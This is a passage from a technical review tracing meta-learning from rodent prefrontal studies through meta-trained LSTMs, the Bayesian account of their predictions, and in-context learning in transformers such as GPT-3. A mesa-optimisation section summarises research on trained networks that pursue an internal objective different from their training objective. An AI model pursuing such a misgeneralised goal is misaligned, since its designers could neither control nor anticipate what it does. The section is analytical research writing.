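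This is the most direct evidence for the theory so far, since one region needed plasticity for slow learning and activity for fast learning. But the groups were small, and the protein does not block every form of plasticity, as the researchers acknowledge. They also blocked plasticity only in the orbitofrontal cortex, so synapses in the striatum could still change from trial to trial, as the standard account says they do, with the orbitofrontal cortex supplying information that this learning needs.

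### Learning a rule about depletion

The mice in the 2023 study became better at following recent rewards. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) taught four rats a rule under which recent rewards were misleading. The rats foraged in a maze with three patches, each with two feeding ports. While a rat stayed in a patch, its ports became less and less likely to give a reward, and the chance of reward recovered once the rat moved to another patch.

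At first, the rats usually stayed until a patch had no rewards left. After several days, they would leave the best patch, visit a poorer one briefly and go back, even if the poorer patch had just rewarded them. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded between 70 and 500 neurons a day in the medial prefrontal cortex and estimated from their activity how strongly a rat was inclined to leave its current patch.

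In early sessions, a reward after arriving in a new patch lowered this estimate, as expected of a learner that relies on recent outcomes. In late sessions, the estimate rose even after a reward, as if the rat expected the patch to run out. In three of the four rats, the estimate also came to drop more sharply when the rat entered a recovered patch, before any reward arrived. Individual neurons encoded value about as strongly as before, so the change was in how the population's activity evolved.

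This fits the claim that slow learning reshapes a faster learning process in neural activity. But Sun and colleagues did not measure or alter synapses, so their recordings don't show what caused the change, or whether the medial prefrontal cortex computed the new values or received them from elsewhere.

### A different teacher for the cortex

Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, tested mice on a two-step task. The mice's dopamine signals reflected knowledge of the task's structure, as the 2018 theory predicts. Rewards strongly influenced both dopamine and the next choices, but activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons at the outcome did not change later choices.

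This result counts against the standard account, in which dopamine turns a reward into a changed preference. It also counts against the idea that the network gets its information about rewards from dopamine, at least in this task, although the rats in Stopper and colleagues' study did respond to such interventions. The main version of the 2018 theory is still consistent with the result, because the network can learn about a reward through the senses.

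Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced their data with a network that divides learning differently between cortex and basal ganglia. Its cortex learns to predict the animal's next observation, and so learns to track the hidden state of the task. Its basal ganglia, which include the striatum, learn values and actions from prediction errors. This is close to the arrangement described in the 2016 caveat, where a model-free learner does well because it represents the state well.

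In both accounts, trained cortical activity, rather than new synaptic changes, lets the animal respond to the latest reward. The accounts differ on what trains the cortex. Wang and colleagues predicted that disturbing dopamine during initial training would keep model-based choices from emerging. That test alone would not decide between the accounts, because the basal ganglia in the rival model also need prediction errors to learn how to act. Recordings of cortical activity could distinguish them better. If the cortex learns by predicting observations, it should come to track the hidden state even when dopamine is disturbed, whereas in the 2018 theory it should not.

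### Which regions, and what training method

The 2018 simulations treated the whole prefrontal cortex as one fully connected network, although its parts differ in their cells and connections. Other parts of the cortex also form loops with the striatum and thalamus, which raises the question of why only the prefrontal loop should learn to learn. Wang and colleagues replied that meta-learning needs both activity that lasts long enough and inputs about recent actions and rewards, and that these may set the prefrontal loop apart. They did not rule out meta-learning elsewhere.

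The later experiments don't single out one region either. Most of the data behind the 2018 simulations came from a loop through the dorsal (upper) part of the prefrontal cortex, whereas Hattori and colleagues found the effect in the orbitofrontal cortex. They suggest that this region selects actions, like the part of the network that outputs the policy, while other regions may evaluate them.

A second objection is that the brain may not be able to train a network in this way. Some of the doubts concern the LSTM, whose gates have no obvious counterpart in a single neuron. The 2018 paper replied that the striatum may control what enters prefrontal circuits, much as gates do, and that the effect requires only recurrence. Hattori and colleagues supported the claim about recurrence by using ordinary recurrent units.

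The outer loop is harder to defend. Dopamine could supply the prediction error, a single number that reaches many synapses. But the simulations also relied on backpropagation through time, which traced the effect of each weight back over 100 steps or more. The theory includes no brain mechanism for this. Wang and colleagues suggested that future work build a more detailed model in which dopamine trains only the gating by the striatum. Hattori and colleagues call backpropagation nonbiological and say their networks are not meant as an accurate model of the brain.

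A related problem is that meta-training itself takes a lot of data, although the review *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* presents meta-learning as a remedy for deep learning's implausibly large need for data. In analysing the spout task, Hattori and colleagues counted mice as late in training from day 15, but the networks only from session 230. Part of this gap comes from the design, because the networks started with no experience and updated their weights only once per session.

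## 2019 to 2020: which algorithm the trained networks had learned

Wang and colleagues showed that their agents adjusted their learning rates and exploited links between arms, but they could not identify the algorithm the hidden state was running. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) addressed this question by analysing the outer loop. They found that the predictions with the lowest possible loss over a task distribution are those of Bayesian inference, with the task distribution as the prior.

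### Why the lowest loss requires Bayesian predictions

In each task episode, the training procedure draws a task θ with probability P(θ) and then generates a sequence x from that task. The network sees x but never θ, so from its side the sequences arrive with the probability

P(x) = Σ P(θ) P(x | θ), summed over all tasks

The network's own predictions, multiplied together over all the steps, assign each sequence a probability q(x). Its log loss is −log q(x), which is large when the network considered the actual sequence unlikely. The expected loss splits into two parts:

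E[−log q(x)] = E[−log P(x)] + E[log (P(x)/q(x))]

The first part is the entropy of the sequences, which training can't reduce because it doesn't contain q. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from P. It equals minus the expected value of log (q(x)/P(x)). Since log u is at most u − 1, that expected value is at most Σ q(x) − Σ P(x) = 0, and it reaches zero only if q equals P. The divergence is therefore never negative, and the loss is lowest only when q = P.

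If the two agree on whole sequences, they also agree at every step, so the network's prediction must be

P(x(t) | past) = Σ P(θ | past) P(x(t) | θ, past)

This is the posterior predictive probability, which averages the predictions for all tasks, weighting each task by its probability given the observations so far. Among all training episodes with the same past, the next observation occurs with this probability, so the network only has to match frequencies and doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule. Ortega and colleagues describe the Bayesian update as amortised, meaning that training performs the computation in advance.

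Suppose the tasks are coins whose probability of heads, θ, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After three heads in four tosses, each θ has a weight proportional to θ³(1 − θ), and the probability of another head is

∫ θ⁴(1 − θ) dθ / ∫ θ³(1 − θ) dθ = (1/30) / (1/20) = 4/6

The best prediction for the probability of heads is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. After three heads in four tosses, a network that predicts 4/6 has an expected loss of 0.918 bits on the next toss, the lowest possible. Predicting the observed frequency of 3/4 raises the loss to 0.943 bits, and predicting 1/2 raises it to 1 bit. The best prediction depends on the task distribution. In the bit-prediction task of Graves and colleagues, where extreme probabilities were more common, the best prediction after three ones in four bits would be 3.5/5, or 0.7.

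The hidden state has to hold only two counts, heads and tails, because the order of the tosses makes no difference to later predictions. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 sequences but only eleven pairs of counts. Ortega and colleagues drew the ideal predictor as a grid in which each point is a pair of counts and each toss leads to a neighbouring point. They then trained an LSTM with 20 cells on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses and plotted its hidden state in two dimensions. The plot looked much like the grid, though they compared the two only by eye.

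The same theory shows that, over a whole sequence, the Bayesian predictor loses at most log(1/P(θ)) more than a predictor given the task θ from the start. For the sixteen Boolean functions used in 2001, this is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, one for each input pair whose output the Bayesian predictor has to guess.

When a network learns from reward, the best policy over the task distribution is still Bayes-optimal, but the outer loop has to find it by gradually improving the agent's own behaviour. Ortega and colleagues also considered training a network to predict the actions of an expert who knows the task. A network trained this way learns Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that the expert would take it. This doesn't maximise expected reward, as the results on the eleven-armed bandit showed.

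### Comparing LSTMs with exact Bayesian agents

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on fourteen tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten involved predicting coin tosses, outcomes with three possible values, or numbers drawn from normal or exponential distributions. The other four were two-armed bandits. The researchers trained ten LSTMs per task on 20-step episodes. Each had 32 units for prediction tasks or 256 for bandits.

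For the prediction tasks, they measured the divergence between the LSTM's predictions and the exact Bayesian ones, summed over the episode. For the bandits, they compared rewards, because two optimal policies can choose different arms when the arms are equally good. By these measures, the trained LSTMs were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents. The training runs differed early on but all converged towards the Bayes-optimal solution.

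To compare the internal states, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if each state of the second has a counterpart in the first, and the two then respond alike to every input. They gave both agents the same inputs and trained a small feedforward network to translate the states of one into states of the other. They measured the error of the translated states, then placed those states in the second agent and checked whether its outputs matched those of the first.

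Translating the LSTM's states into Bayesian ones worked well, but translating Bayesian states into LSTM ones often produced outputs that didn't match. Mikulik and colleagues think the LSTM stores more than it needs. For example, it may have different states for heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads because training doesn't require it to merge them. The exact agent has one state for both, so a translation from that state can't recover the LSTM's two. The method may also have contributed to the mismatch, since it set only the main two to four dimensions of the LSTM's state and left the rest at their average values.

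Translating the LSTM's states into Bayesian states succeeded, but this is weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than it seems. It often worked about as well for untrained LSTMs, probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own state. If a translator can recover the counts from the LSTM's state, and the LSTM already behaves like the exact agent, the outputs will match however the LSTM uses its memory. Placing Bayesian states in the LSTM tests more directly whether it relies on the counts, and those results were mixed. The study therefore supports the claim that the LSTM behaves like the exact agent much better than the claim that it performs the same internal computation.

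Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to a wider range of tasks, including bandits whose payouts change, in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. They again found that RL² agents can reach an optimal policy without a compact Bayesian state. The states came closer to Bayesian ones when the recurrent network learned to predict observations and rewards and a separate network learned to act. This division closely resembles the one between cortex and basal ganglia proposed by Blanco-Pozo and colleagues.

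### How the inner loop differs from ordinary training

*Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019) examined whether a meta-trained LSTM learns in the same way as an ordinary network in training, only faster, by comparing the order in which the two learn the parts of a problem.

In linear regression, the target was a matrix that stretches inputs by different factors in different directions. Ordinary training of a two-layer network learns the most stretched directions first. In nonlinear regression, the target was a sum of five sine waves, and ordinary training learns low frequencies before high ones. The third problem was a bandit with five situations, each with its own best action, where learning the right action for one situation interferes with learning the others. The table shows the ratio of the slower part's learning time to the faster part's.

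| Problem | Slower and faster part | Ordinary training | LSTM's inner loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | directions whose stretch differs 50-fold | 9 | 1.05 |
| Nonlinear regression | fifth and first frequency | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Bandit with five situations | last and first situation learned | about 400 | 4.3 |

The LSTM learned all the parts at nearly the same time, and so did exact or approximate Bayesian inference on the two regression problems. The architecture doesn't explain the difference, because the same kind of LSTM learned the parts in the usual staggered order when Rabinowitz trained it on a single regression problem. The outer loop was slow, taking 80 million training episodes for linear regression and two billion for the bandit.

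These results are evidence against the inner loop being a fast copy of how a deep network trains, but they don't rule out gradient descent on a simpler model. With the inputs used here, gradient descent on a single-layer linear model would also learn every direction at the same rate, because the staggered order in linear regression comes from training two layers whose weights are multiplied together.

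### Limits of the Bayesian argument

The derivation identifies the best predictor but doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, state that some setting of the weights must give the Bayesian predictions and that training must find that setting. They also prove that a model without memory, however large, can't in general give those predictions.

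Mikulik and colleagues tested the effect of memory by replacing the LSTM with feedforward networks that saw only the most recent steps. Networks with a short window performed much worse. With a window as long as the episode, they nearly matched the LSTM on some tasks but levelled off below its performance on others.

Given enough memory, recurrent networks can approximate quite complicated inference. Genewein and colleagues used sequences of 256 coin tosses in which the coin's bias changed at hidden moments. The exact predictor has to average over a huge number of ways to divide the sequence into segments. A trained LSTM matched its average loss over 10,000 sequences. (Transformers also learned to approximate such predictors, and related ideas appear in Bayesian accounts of language models.)

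Training a network to find a good policy can be harder than building one that can represent it. The GRU could imitate the Gittins policy but did worse when trained from reward. Kuo and colleagues report a similar difficulty in tasks where the agent has to seek out information, including a harder variant of the eleven-armed bandit. Only the version trained to predict its observations learned the optimal policy.

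*Alchemy* (2021) introduced a benchmark and a nearly ideal Bayesian player, which scored 284.4 on it, compared with 145.7 for a random heuristic. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used the benchmark to study environments where model-free methods fail. RL² agents learn by model-free methods.

Even a perfectly trained network isn't guaranteed to work outside its task distribution. If no coin in training had a probability of heads above 0.5, exact Bayesian inference with that prior would never predict heads with a higher probability, even after a hundred heads in a row. Similarly, an LSTM in Rabinowitz's study that was meta-trained on functions made up of three particular frequencies didn't fit other frequencies at all.

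A network can also depart from Bayesian inference on unfamiliar tasks. In linear regression, the LSTM increasingly underestimated the stretch in directions where it was larger than almost any in training. The exact Bayesian estimate would not have this problem, because doubling all the target values doubles the estimate. When Rabinowitz meta-trained on larger matrices, the failure began at larger stretches, which suggests that the LSTM's units saturate beyond the range they learned to handle. The LSTM did not have this problem with stretches smaller than those in training. The theory predicts neither result, since the training loss doesn't constrain the network on sequences that never occur in training.

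For agents that learn from reward, *VariBAD* (2019) anticipated that on unfamiliar tasks the agent's inference about the task would be wrong and its policy would be unable to use the changed beliefs. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) reports that RL² did worse when a simulated cheetah had to run in the opposite direction from meta-training, but was generally more robust than MAML as tasks moved further from those in training. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. They have no separate response to a lack of knowledge, so the paper proposes changes to meta-training that make agents sensitive to it.

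### Mesa-optimisation

Meta-learning can also arise without anyone designing a set of tasks. Ortega and colleagues considered a network with a finite number of memory states that receives an endless stream of data from one source. The network must return to at least one state repeatedly. Each stretch between returns then works like a new task episode, and continued training can favour learning within these stretches. The researchers warned that designers can't easily control what such a network learns to do.

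Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider the case where a trained network is itself an optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for weights with a low loss. If it produces a network that runs its own optimisation, they call the network a mesa-optimiser and gradient descent the base optimiser.

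The danger is that the network's objective may differ from the one used in training. In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors, and all the doors in training are red. The agent could learn to pursue red things instead. In a building with blue doors, it would skilfully find its way to red objects that aren't doors.

Hubinger and colleagues used the term mesa-optimisation for cases where a network comes to optimise because this helps with some other task. Learned optimisers were not their main concern, because people give them optimising as their task. The work of Wang and colleagues and the RL² paper seemed to them closer to producing mesa-optimisers than any other existing machine learning research. They reported the internal learning procedures in both papers as the researchers' claims and did not confirm that the networks ran a search.

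They expected recurrent networks to be more likely mesa-optimisers because they can store intermediate results. They also expected varied tasks to favour internal search, and illustrated this with a simple model. Let P be the total optimisation done in training, N the number of task variants, x the optimisation the network does itself on each variant, and f(x) the amount of training needed to build that ability. Each variant then benefits from

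(P − f(x))/N + x

If f(x) = 50x, each unit of internal optimisation adds 1 and subtracts 50/N, so it gives a net gain once there are more than 50 variants. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, one of which is that each variant needs a completely different policy. That assumption doesn't hold for the coins, which all need the same two counts and the same formula.

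Near-optimal behaviour therefore doesn't show that a network searches. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the general point with a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without optimising anything, and with tic-tac-toe, which a program can play perfectly by following simple rules. The ideal coin predictor only updates a count and divides. Bandits involve a choice, but the exact agents used by Mikulik and colleagues picked the arm with the higher Gittins index, and these indices were computed in advance. Comparing two numbers is a search only in a very weak sense. An LSTM could do the same, with all the planning already done in the outer loop.

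Learning within an episode also doesn't settle whether a network is an optimiser. Computing a running mean is mathematically a form of gradient descent on squared error, but the unit that computes it doesn't explicitly represent that error or compare alternatives. Whether it counts as an optimiser depends on how strictly one reads the definition, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition exists.

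The simulation test can't show whether a network is searching, because it compares the agents' states after each observation, not the computation that leads from one state to the next. A network that looked up its next action and one that searched for it could pass through the same states and get the same score. To tell them apart, researchers would need to look for possible actions and their expected results in the network's activity before it acts, then change that activity to see whether its choice changes.

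## 2020 to 2023: what research on transformers took over

Researchers had designed the training tasks for the 2001 LSTM, the memory networks and RL². *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported learning with fixed weights in a network for which nobody had designed any tasks. The network, GPT-3, was a transformer with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Given a few worked examples of a task in its input, or prompt, GPT-3 could often complete a further case.

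### GPT-3 and the two loops

Brown and colleagues described this in terms of meta-learning. Pretraining is the outer loop, which sets the weights. The inner loop is whatever adaptation happens while the model reads one sequence, and they named it in-context learning. Other researchers had sometimes called this "zero-shot transfer" because the weights stayed fixed, but that name is confusing when the prompt contains examples. In the GPT-3 paper, a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt has as many examples as fit into the model's window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100.

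"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, lists matching networks, RL², learned optimisers and MAML in its related-work section. It calls GPT-3's approach "most structurally similar to RL2" and says it also resembles the 2001 experiments of Hochreiter and colleagues, because in all three the inner loop runs in the network's activations and only the outer loop changes the weights.

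In one respect, few-shot prompting is closer to the 2001 experiments than to RL². A few-shot prompt supplies correct answers, as the delayed targets did, whereas RL² learns from rewards for its own actions. GPT-3's outer loop differs from both because it lowers the prediction error on every token of ordinary text, without specifically targeting the ability to learn. But pretraining still favours learning from earlier text, because text often repeats a pattern. For example, a model that has worked out the pattern of a list from its first nine lines will predict the tenth line better. Brown and colleagues suggested that text prediction contains a "natural" broad distribution of tasks, which people would otherwise have to assemble by hand.

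GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Across 42 benchmarks, performance with several examples rose faster with model size than performance with none, so Brown and colleagues thought larger models might be better meta-learners. But GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even with examples.

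The trivia result doesn't show what the model learned from its prompt. The example questions and answers don't contain the answer to the next question, so they can only have shown GPT-3 what kind of response to give, or helped it use what it already knew. Brown and colleagues raised this problem themselves, describing a spectrum from recognising a familiar task in a new format to learning a skill from nothing. They thought GPT-3's place on it might vary by task. Translation, they argued, must be learned in pretraining, while unscrambling words or using invented ones seemed more likely to be new learning. They defined "meta-learning" to cover both ends of the spectrum. Feldkamp and Puskorius had faced the same ambiguity in 1997, when they called their controller's ability context recognition.

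*Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) tested GPT-3 on regression problems. GPT-3 matched or slightly outperformed Bayesian linear regression with a standard prior, which suggests that it was using the data and not just recognising the format. When a prompt contained several tasks, it also did better on the last than on the first. The paper attributes this to a prior that adapts to the tasks, so the earlier tasks in the prompt work like a small outer loop.

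The vocabulary spread, though not always with the same meaning. Russin and colleagues treat "inner-loop", "in-context" and "mesa-optimization" as names for the same level of learning, although Hubinger and colleagues had reserved "mesa-optimization" for networks that run an internal search. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still classes in-context learning as meta-learning but reverses the loops, describing the pretrained model as the inner loop and the examples in the prompt as guiding the outer loop.

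### Learning functions from a prompt

It is hard to tell whether a task is new to a language model, because nobody knows everything in its training text. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by training transformers from scratch on mathematical functions. It cites Hochreiter and colleagues (2001) and Santoro and colleagues (2016) among the most relevant earlier work, and its set-up is very close to the one in the 2001 paper.

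| | LSTM, 2001 | Transformer, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Boolean, semi-linear and quadratic, all with two inputs | linear with 20 inputs; also sparse linear functions, decision trees and small neural networks |
| Order of the data | x(j) arrives together with y(j−1) | x(1), y(1), x(2), y(2) and so on, as separate items |
| Loss | squared error at every step | squared error after every number of examples, averaged |
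| Test | new functions, except in the Boolean case | new functions, and some changes to the distribution |
| Memory of the task | hidden state of fixed size | activations at all earlier positions |

Both ways of ordering the data prevent the network from copying the current answer. The transformer predicts at the position of x(j), and its attention layers can read only that position and earlier ones, so they cannot read y(j). Unlike a recurrent network's memory, the transformer's grows with every item, so the total computation for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, as Irie and Gershman explain.

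The linear functions have the form f(x) = w · x, where Garg and colleagues drew the 20 numbers in w, and those in each x, from a normal distribution. Least squares is the natural standard here. Each example without noise fixes one more direction of w, so after k examples the expected squared error, divided by 20, is

1 − k/20, for k up to 20

The least squares error is 1 at the start, 0.5 after 10 examples and 0 after 20. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, close to least squares but not quite equal to it. The hardest point is probably at 20 examples, because the last example has to determine the last direction, and small inaccuracies in the earlier ones can have a large effect.

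The transformer must have reached this accuracy by combining the examples in the prompt, not by recalling a function from training. Training covered about 32 million functions, but Garg and colleagues calculated that the one closest to a new function would still give an error of about 0.2. On the other kinds of function, the transformer matched or outperformed algorithms designed for them.

The 2001 LSTM needed about 35 examples to learn six coefficients, while the transformer learned 20 coefficients almost exactly from 40. This is weak evidence about the architectures, because the transformer was far larger and trained on far more functions. Hochreiter and colleagues wanted a better learning algorithm. Garg and colleagues instead wanted a controlled example of in-context learning, and chose a problem that least squares already solves.

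### A prior that anyone can sample from

Two lines of work applied the Bayesian account of the inner loop to transformers. In one, *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) used it to build a practical tool, the prior-data fitted network. To train one, they repeatedly drew a function from a prior, generated a data set from it, hid some of the answers and had the transformer predict them from the rest. Any program that generates data sets can serve as the prior. The trained network takes a real data set and a new input, and makes its prediction in a single pass.

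Müller and colleagues proved that their loss equals the average divergence from the exact Bayesian prediction, plus a constant. Ortega and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2019. Müller and colleagues cite that work as related research on learning to do inference, but credit a different 2019 paper with the derivation they extended. They cite the 2001 and 2016 papers on recurrent networks for the idea of learning to learn in a single forward pass.

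Müller and colleagues said their work differed from earlier meta-learning mainly in its use of artificial data, which let them show that the network had learned Bayesian inference. But Santoro and colleagues had already compared a memory network with a Gaussian process, and Mikulik and colleagues, whom the paper doesn't cite, had compared LSTMs with exact Bayesian predictors. The larger change was that Müller and colleagues removed the signals that mark each item's position in a transformer's input sequence, so the order of the examples can't affect its predictions. Order had been one of the plain LSTM's main problems on images.

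For a Gaussian process with known settings, the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. When the settings are unknown, no exact formula exists, but the network came closer to the right answer than the standard approximation and was more than 200 times faster.

They also used a prior that would be very hard to handle otherwise, in which each training data set came from a neural network with random architecture and weights. Müller and colleagues then tested the trained transformer on about twenty real tables, with 30 labelled rows at a time. It did better than XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, on twelve tables and worse on seven, with two ties. It took 13 seconds, against about 21 hours for XGBoost, but XGBoost's time includes a search for good settings, while the transformer's leaves out its meta-training. All the problems were also small, with two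 equally common classes. By 2025, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues had developed a successor, TabPFN, that could handle tables of up to 10,000 rows.

Later experiments support the Bayesian claim but show where it weakens. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that a ten-layer transformer can approximate the Bayes-optimal predictor, though less easily when the inputs have more dimensions or the prior has more components. *Universal priors* (2026) compares a pretrained transformer with an exact Bayesian estimator on problems with two, five or ten possible priors. The two were very close, although the researchers had picked cases where even the exact estimator makes sizeable errors.

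### Inferring a concept from text

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied the Bayesian account to language models. They assumed that each pretraining document has a hidden concept, such as the typical structure of a short biography, which shapes the whole text. To predict the next token well, the model has to infer the concept from what it has read so far. When a prompt contains several examples of one task, the same inference picks out the concept they share:

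p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt), summed over all concepts

If the prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then "Marie Curie was" should continue with "Polish", not "a physicist". If the nationality pattern starts with a probability of 1%, the alternative has 99%, and each example is five times as likely under the nationality pattern, the probability of the nationality pattern rises to 56% after three examples and 97% after five.

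Prompts, however, are unnatural text. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins between examples can mislead the model. If each join favours the wrong pattern by a factor of two, each example favours the nationality pattern by a net factor of 2.5, and that pattern needs ten examples to reach 99%. If each join favours the wrong pattern by a factor of six, every further example makes the nationality pattern less likely. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the most likely output is correct whenever the evidence within the examples outweighs the error from the joins. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join.

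They then trained small models on artificial documents generated from five concepts, each a hidden Markov model, which generates tokens from a chain of hidden states. The table gives accuracy in per cent on prompts with 64 examples, for vocabularies of 50 and 150 tokens.

| Model | Parameters | 50 tokens | 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 60.2 | 92.8 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 81.2 | 98.4 |
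| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 84.7 | 98.1 |
| LSTM | 28 million | 95.8 | 99.2 |

The LSTM did best although it was the smallest model, so in-context learning from documents doesn't depend on attention. Xie and colleagues thought the LSTM might have an advantage because it resembles a hidden Markov model. They also argued that larger transformers learn better in context even at the same pretraining loss, but the gap between 12 and 16 layers is within the margin of error.

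In-context learning disappeared when all the documents came from a single concept, which matches the 2001 rule that training data must come from many functions. It also failed when the prompts used concepts missing from the pretraining data. Xie and colleagues thus explained the recognition end of Brown and colleagues' spectrum, and their proof assumes that the prompt's concept is already familiar.

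*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning. That is fair for language models, but Ortega and colleagues had given the same account of networks with memory two years before Xie and colleagues did. Xie and colleagues don't cite that work, RL² or the 2001 experiments, and their short discussion of meta-learning refers only to Ravi and Larochelle's learned optimiser.

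It is doubtful that large language models behave this way. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence from the same year that they violate the martingale property, which Bayesian predictions must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. The property requires that the average of the possible next predictions, weighted by the probabilities the predictor assigns to the outcomes, equal the current prediction. The coin predictor from the previous section gives heads a probability of 4/6 after three heads in four tosses. Another head would raise this to 5/7 and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The weighted average is (4/6)(5/7) + (2/6)(4/7) = 4/6, so the property holds. A model that fails this test can still learn from examples, but it isn't an exact Bayesian learner.

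### Reward without a recurrent core

Learning from reward passed to transformers in three main designs. Each kept a different part of RL².

In 2022, Laskin and colleagues introduced Algorithm Distillation. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and recorded each complete learning history, from the first clumsy attempts to the last successful ones. A transformer then learned to predict every action from the history before it, by minimising

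−Σ log π(a(t) | s(t), all earlier states, actions and rewards in the window)

Because the recorded actions improve over time, the transformer has to reproduce the improvement to predict them well. This works only if its context window spans several attempts, since a single attempt shows little improvement. On new tasks, the trained transformer improved with its weights fixed, sometimes faster than the algorithm that had produced the recordings.

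Algorithm Distillation kept RL²'s inputs and its memory across attempts, but used a transformer instead of a recurrent network and imitation instead of reinforcement learning in the outer loop. Duan and colleagues had similarly trained a GRU to imitate the Gittins policy. Laskin and colleagues compared Algorithm Distillation with RL² and treated RL²'s final performance as an approximate upper limit, because RL² could gather its own experience during training.

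The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which Lee and colleagues presented in 2023, takes a collection of past interactions with a task and a current state, and is trained to predict the optimal action in that state. It needs no learning histories. Like RL², it infers the task from actions and rewards, but supervised learning replaces the outer loop, so training requires knowing the optimal actions for the training tasks. Ortega and colleagues had argued that a network trained to predict the actions of an expert who knows the task learns Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues proved a similar result for their transformer, and on bandits it performed about as well as Thompson sampling. It should also share Thompson sampling's weakness on the eleven-armed bandit of Wang and colleagues, because the informative arm would never be a training target.

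DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, also from 2023, kept RL²'s outer loop and its memory across attempts but replaced the recurrent core with Transformer-XL, a transformer that can read stored activations from earlier parts of the sequence. DeepMind trained the agent on an enormous range of tasks in simulated three-dimensional worlds with varying layouts, rules and goals, choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it at the time.

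The agent adapted to new tasks within minutes, about as fast as human players, although it had trained for billions of steps in worlds of the same kind. Larger networks, longer memories and more varied tasks all improved its results. In 2017, Mishra and colleagues had found that attention alone did no better than chance on tasks with reward. The Adaptive Agent succeeded at such tasks with a transformer, but it used far more training and a different learning algorithm.

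### An old method or a new finding

Irie and Lake (2024) write in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* that sequence models that meta-learn "are not new". They trace such models to early proposals for recurrent networks and to the successful implementation by Hochreiter and colleagues, and note that the same approach is now often called in-context learning. On this view, the transformer is one of several networks that can learn this way. Irie and Gershman's definition also covers any sequence model that learns a new task from demonstrations in its input, which includes the LSTM of 2001.

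Xie and colleagues make a different distinction, writing that meta-learners are trained to learn, while in-context learning emerges from pretraining on text. GPT-3's developers had not arranged its data into tasks, shuffled labels or delayed targets. None of the recurrent experiments had shown that training on ordinary text would be enough to produce in-context learning.

The recurrent work has a strong claim to priority on the method, and the GPT-3 paper supports it. The emergence of in-context learning from text was a real discovery, but saying that the models were "not trained to learn" overstates it. Irie and Lake argue that a network acquires an ability when its training objective rewards the ability and its data offer practice, and that predicting varied text provides some of both. In 2019, Ortega and colleagues had warned that meta-learning could arise in a network trained on a single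 stream of data. Even Xie and colleagues' artificial documents amount to a task distribution, with one concept per document, and in-context learning vanished when all the documents shared a single concept. It was harder to foresee that a model would apply what it had learned from whole documents to prompts, which string together unrelated examples as ordinary text rarely does.

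## 2021 to 2026: what accounts of transformers changed

In the recurrent experiments, researchers defined the tasks. They drew a new function or reshuffled the labels for each episode, and usually reset the network before the next one. GPT-3's training text was not divided into tasks this way. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the properties of ordinary data that make a transformer learn in context without such divisions. Adam Santoro and his co-author Jane Wang had each led a 2016 paper on recurrent meta-learning.

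### Fixed labels and bursty data

Chan and colleagues returned to the handwritten characters of Omniglot, but gave each character the same label throughout training, as in ordinary classification. Each training sequence contained eight labelled drawings, followed by a ninth whose label the transformer had to predict. In "bursty" sequences, the character in the ninth drawing had already appeared three times. Another character also appeared three times, so the network couldn't rely on choosing the most common label. In the remaining sequences, the characters were chosen at random.

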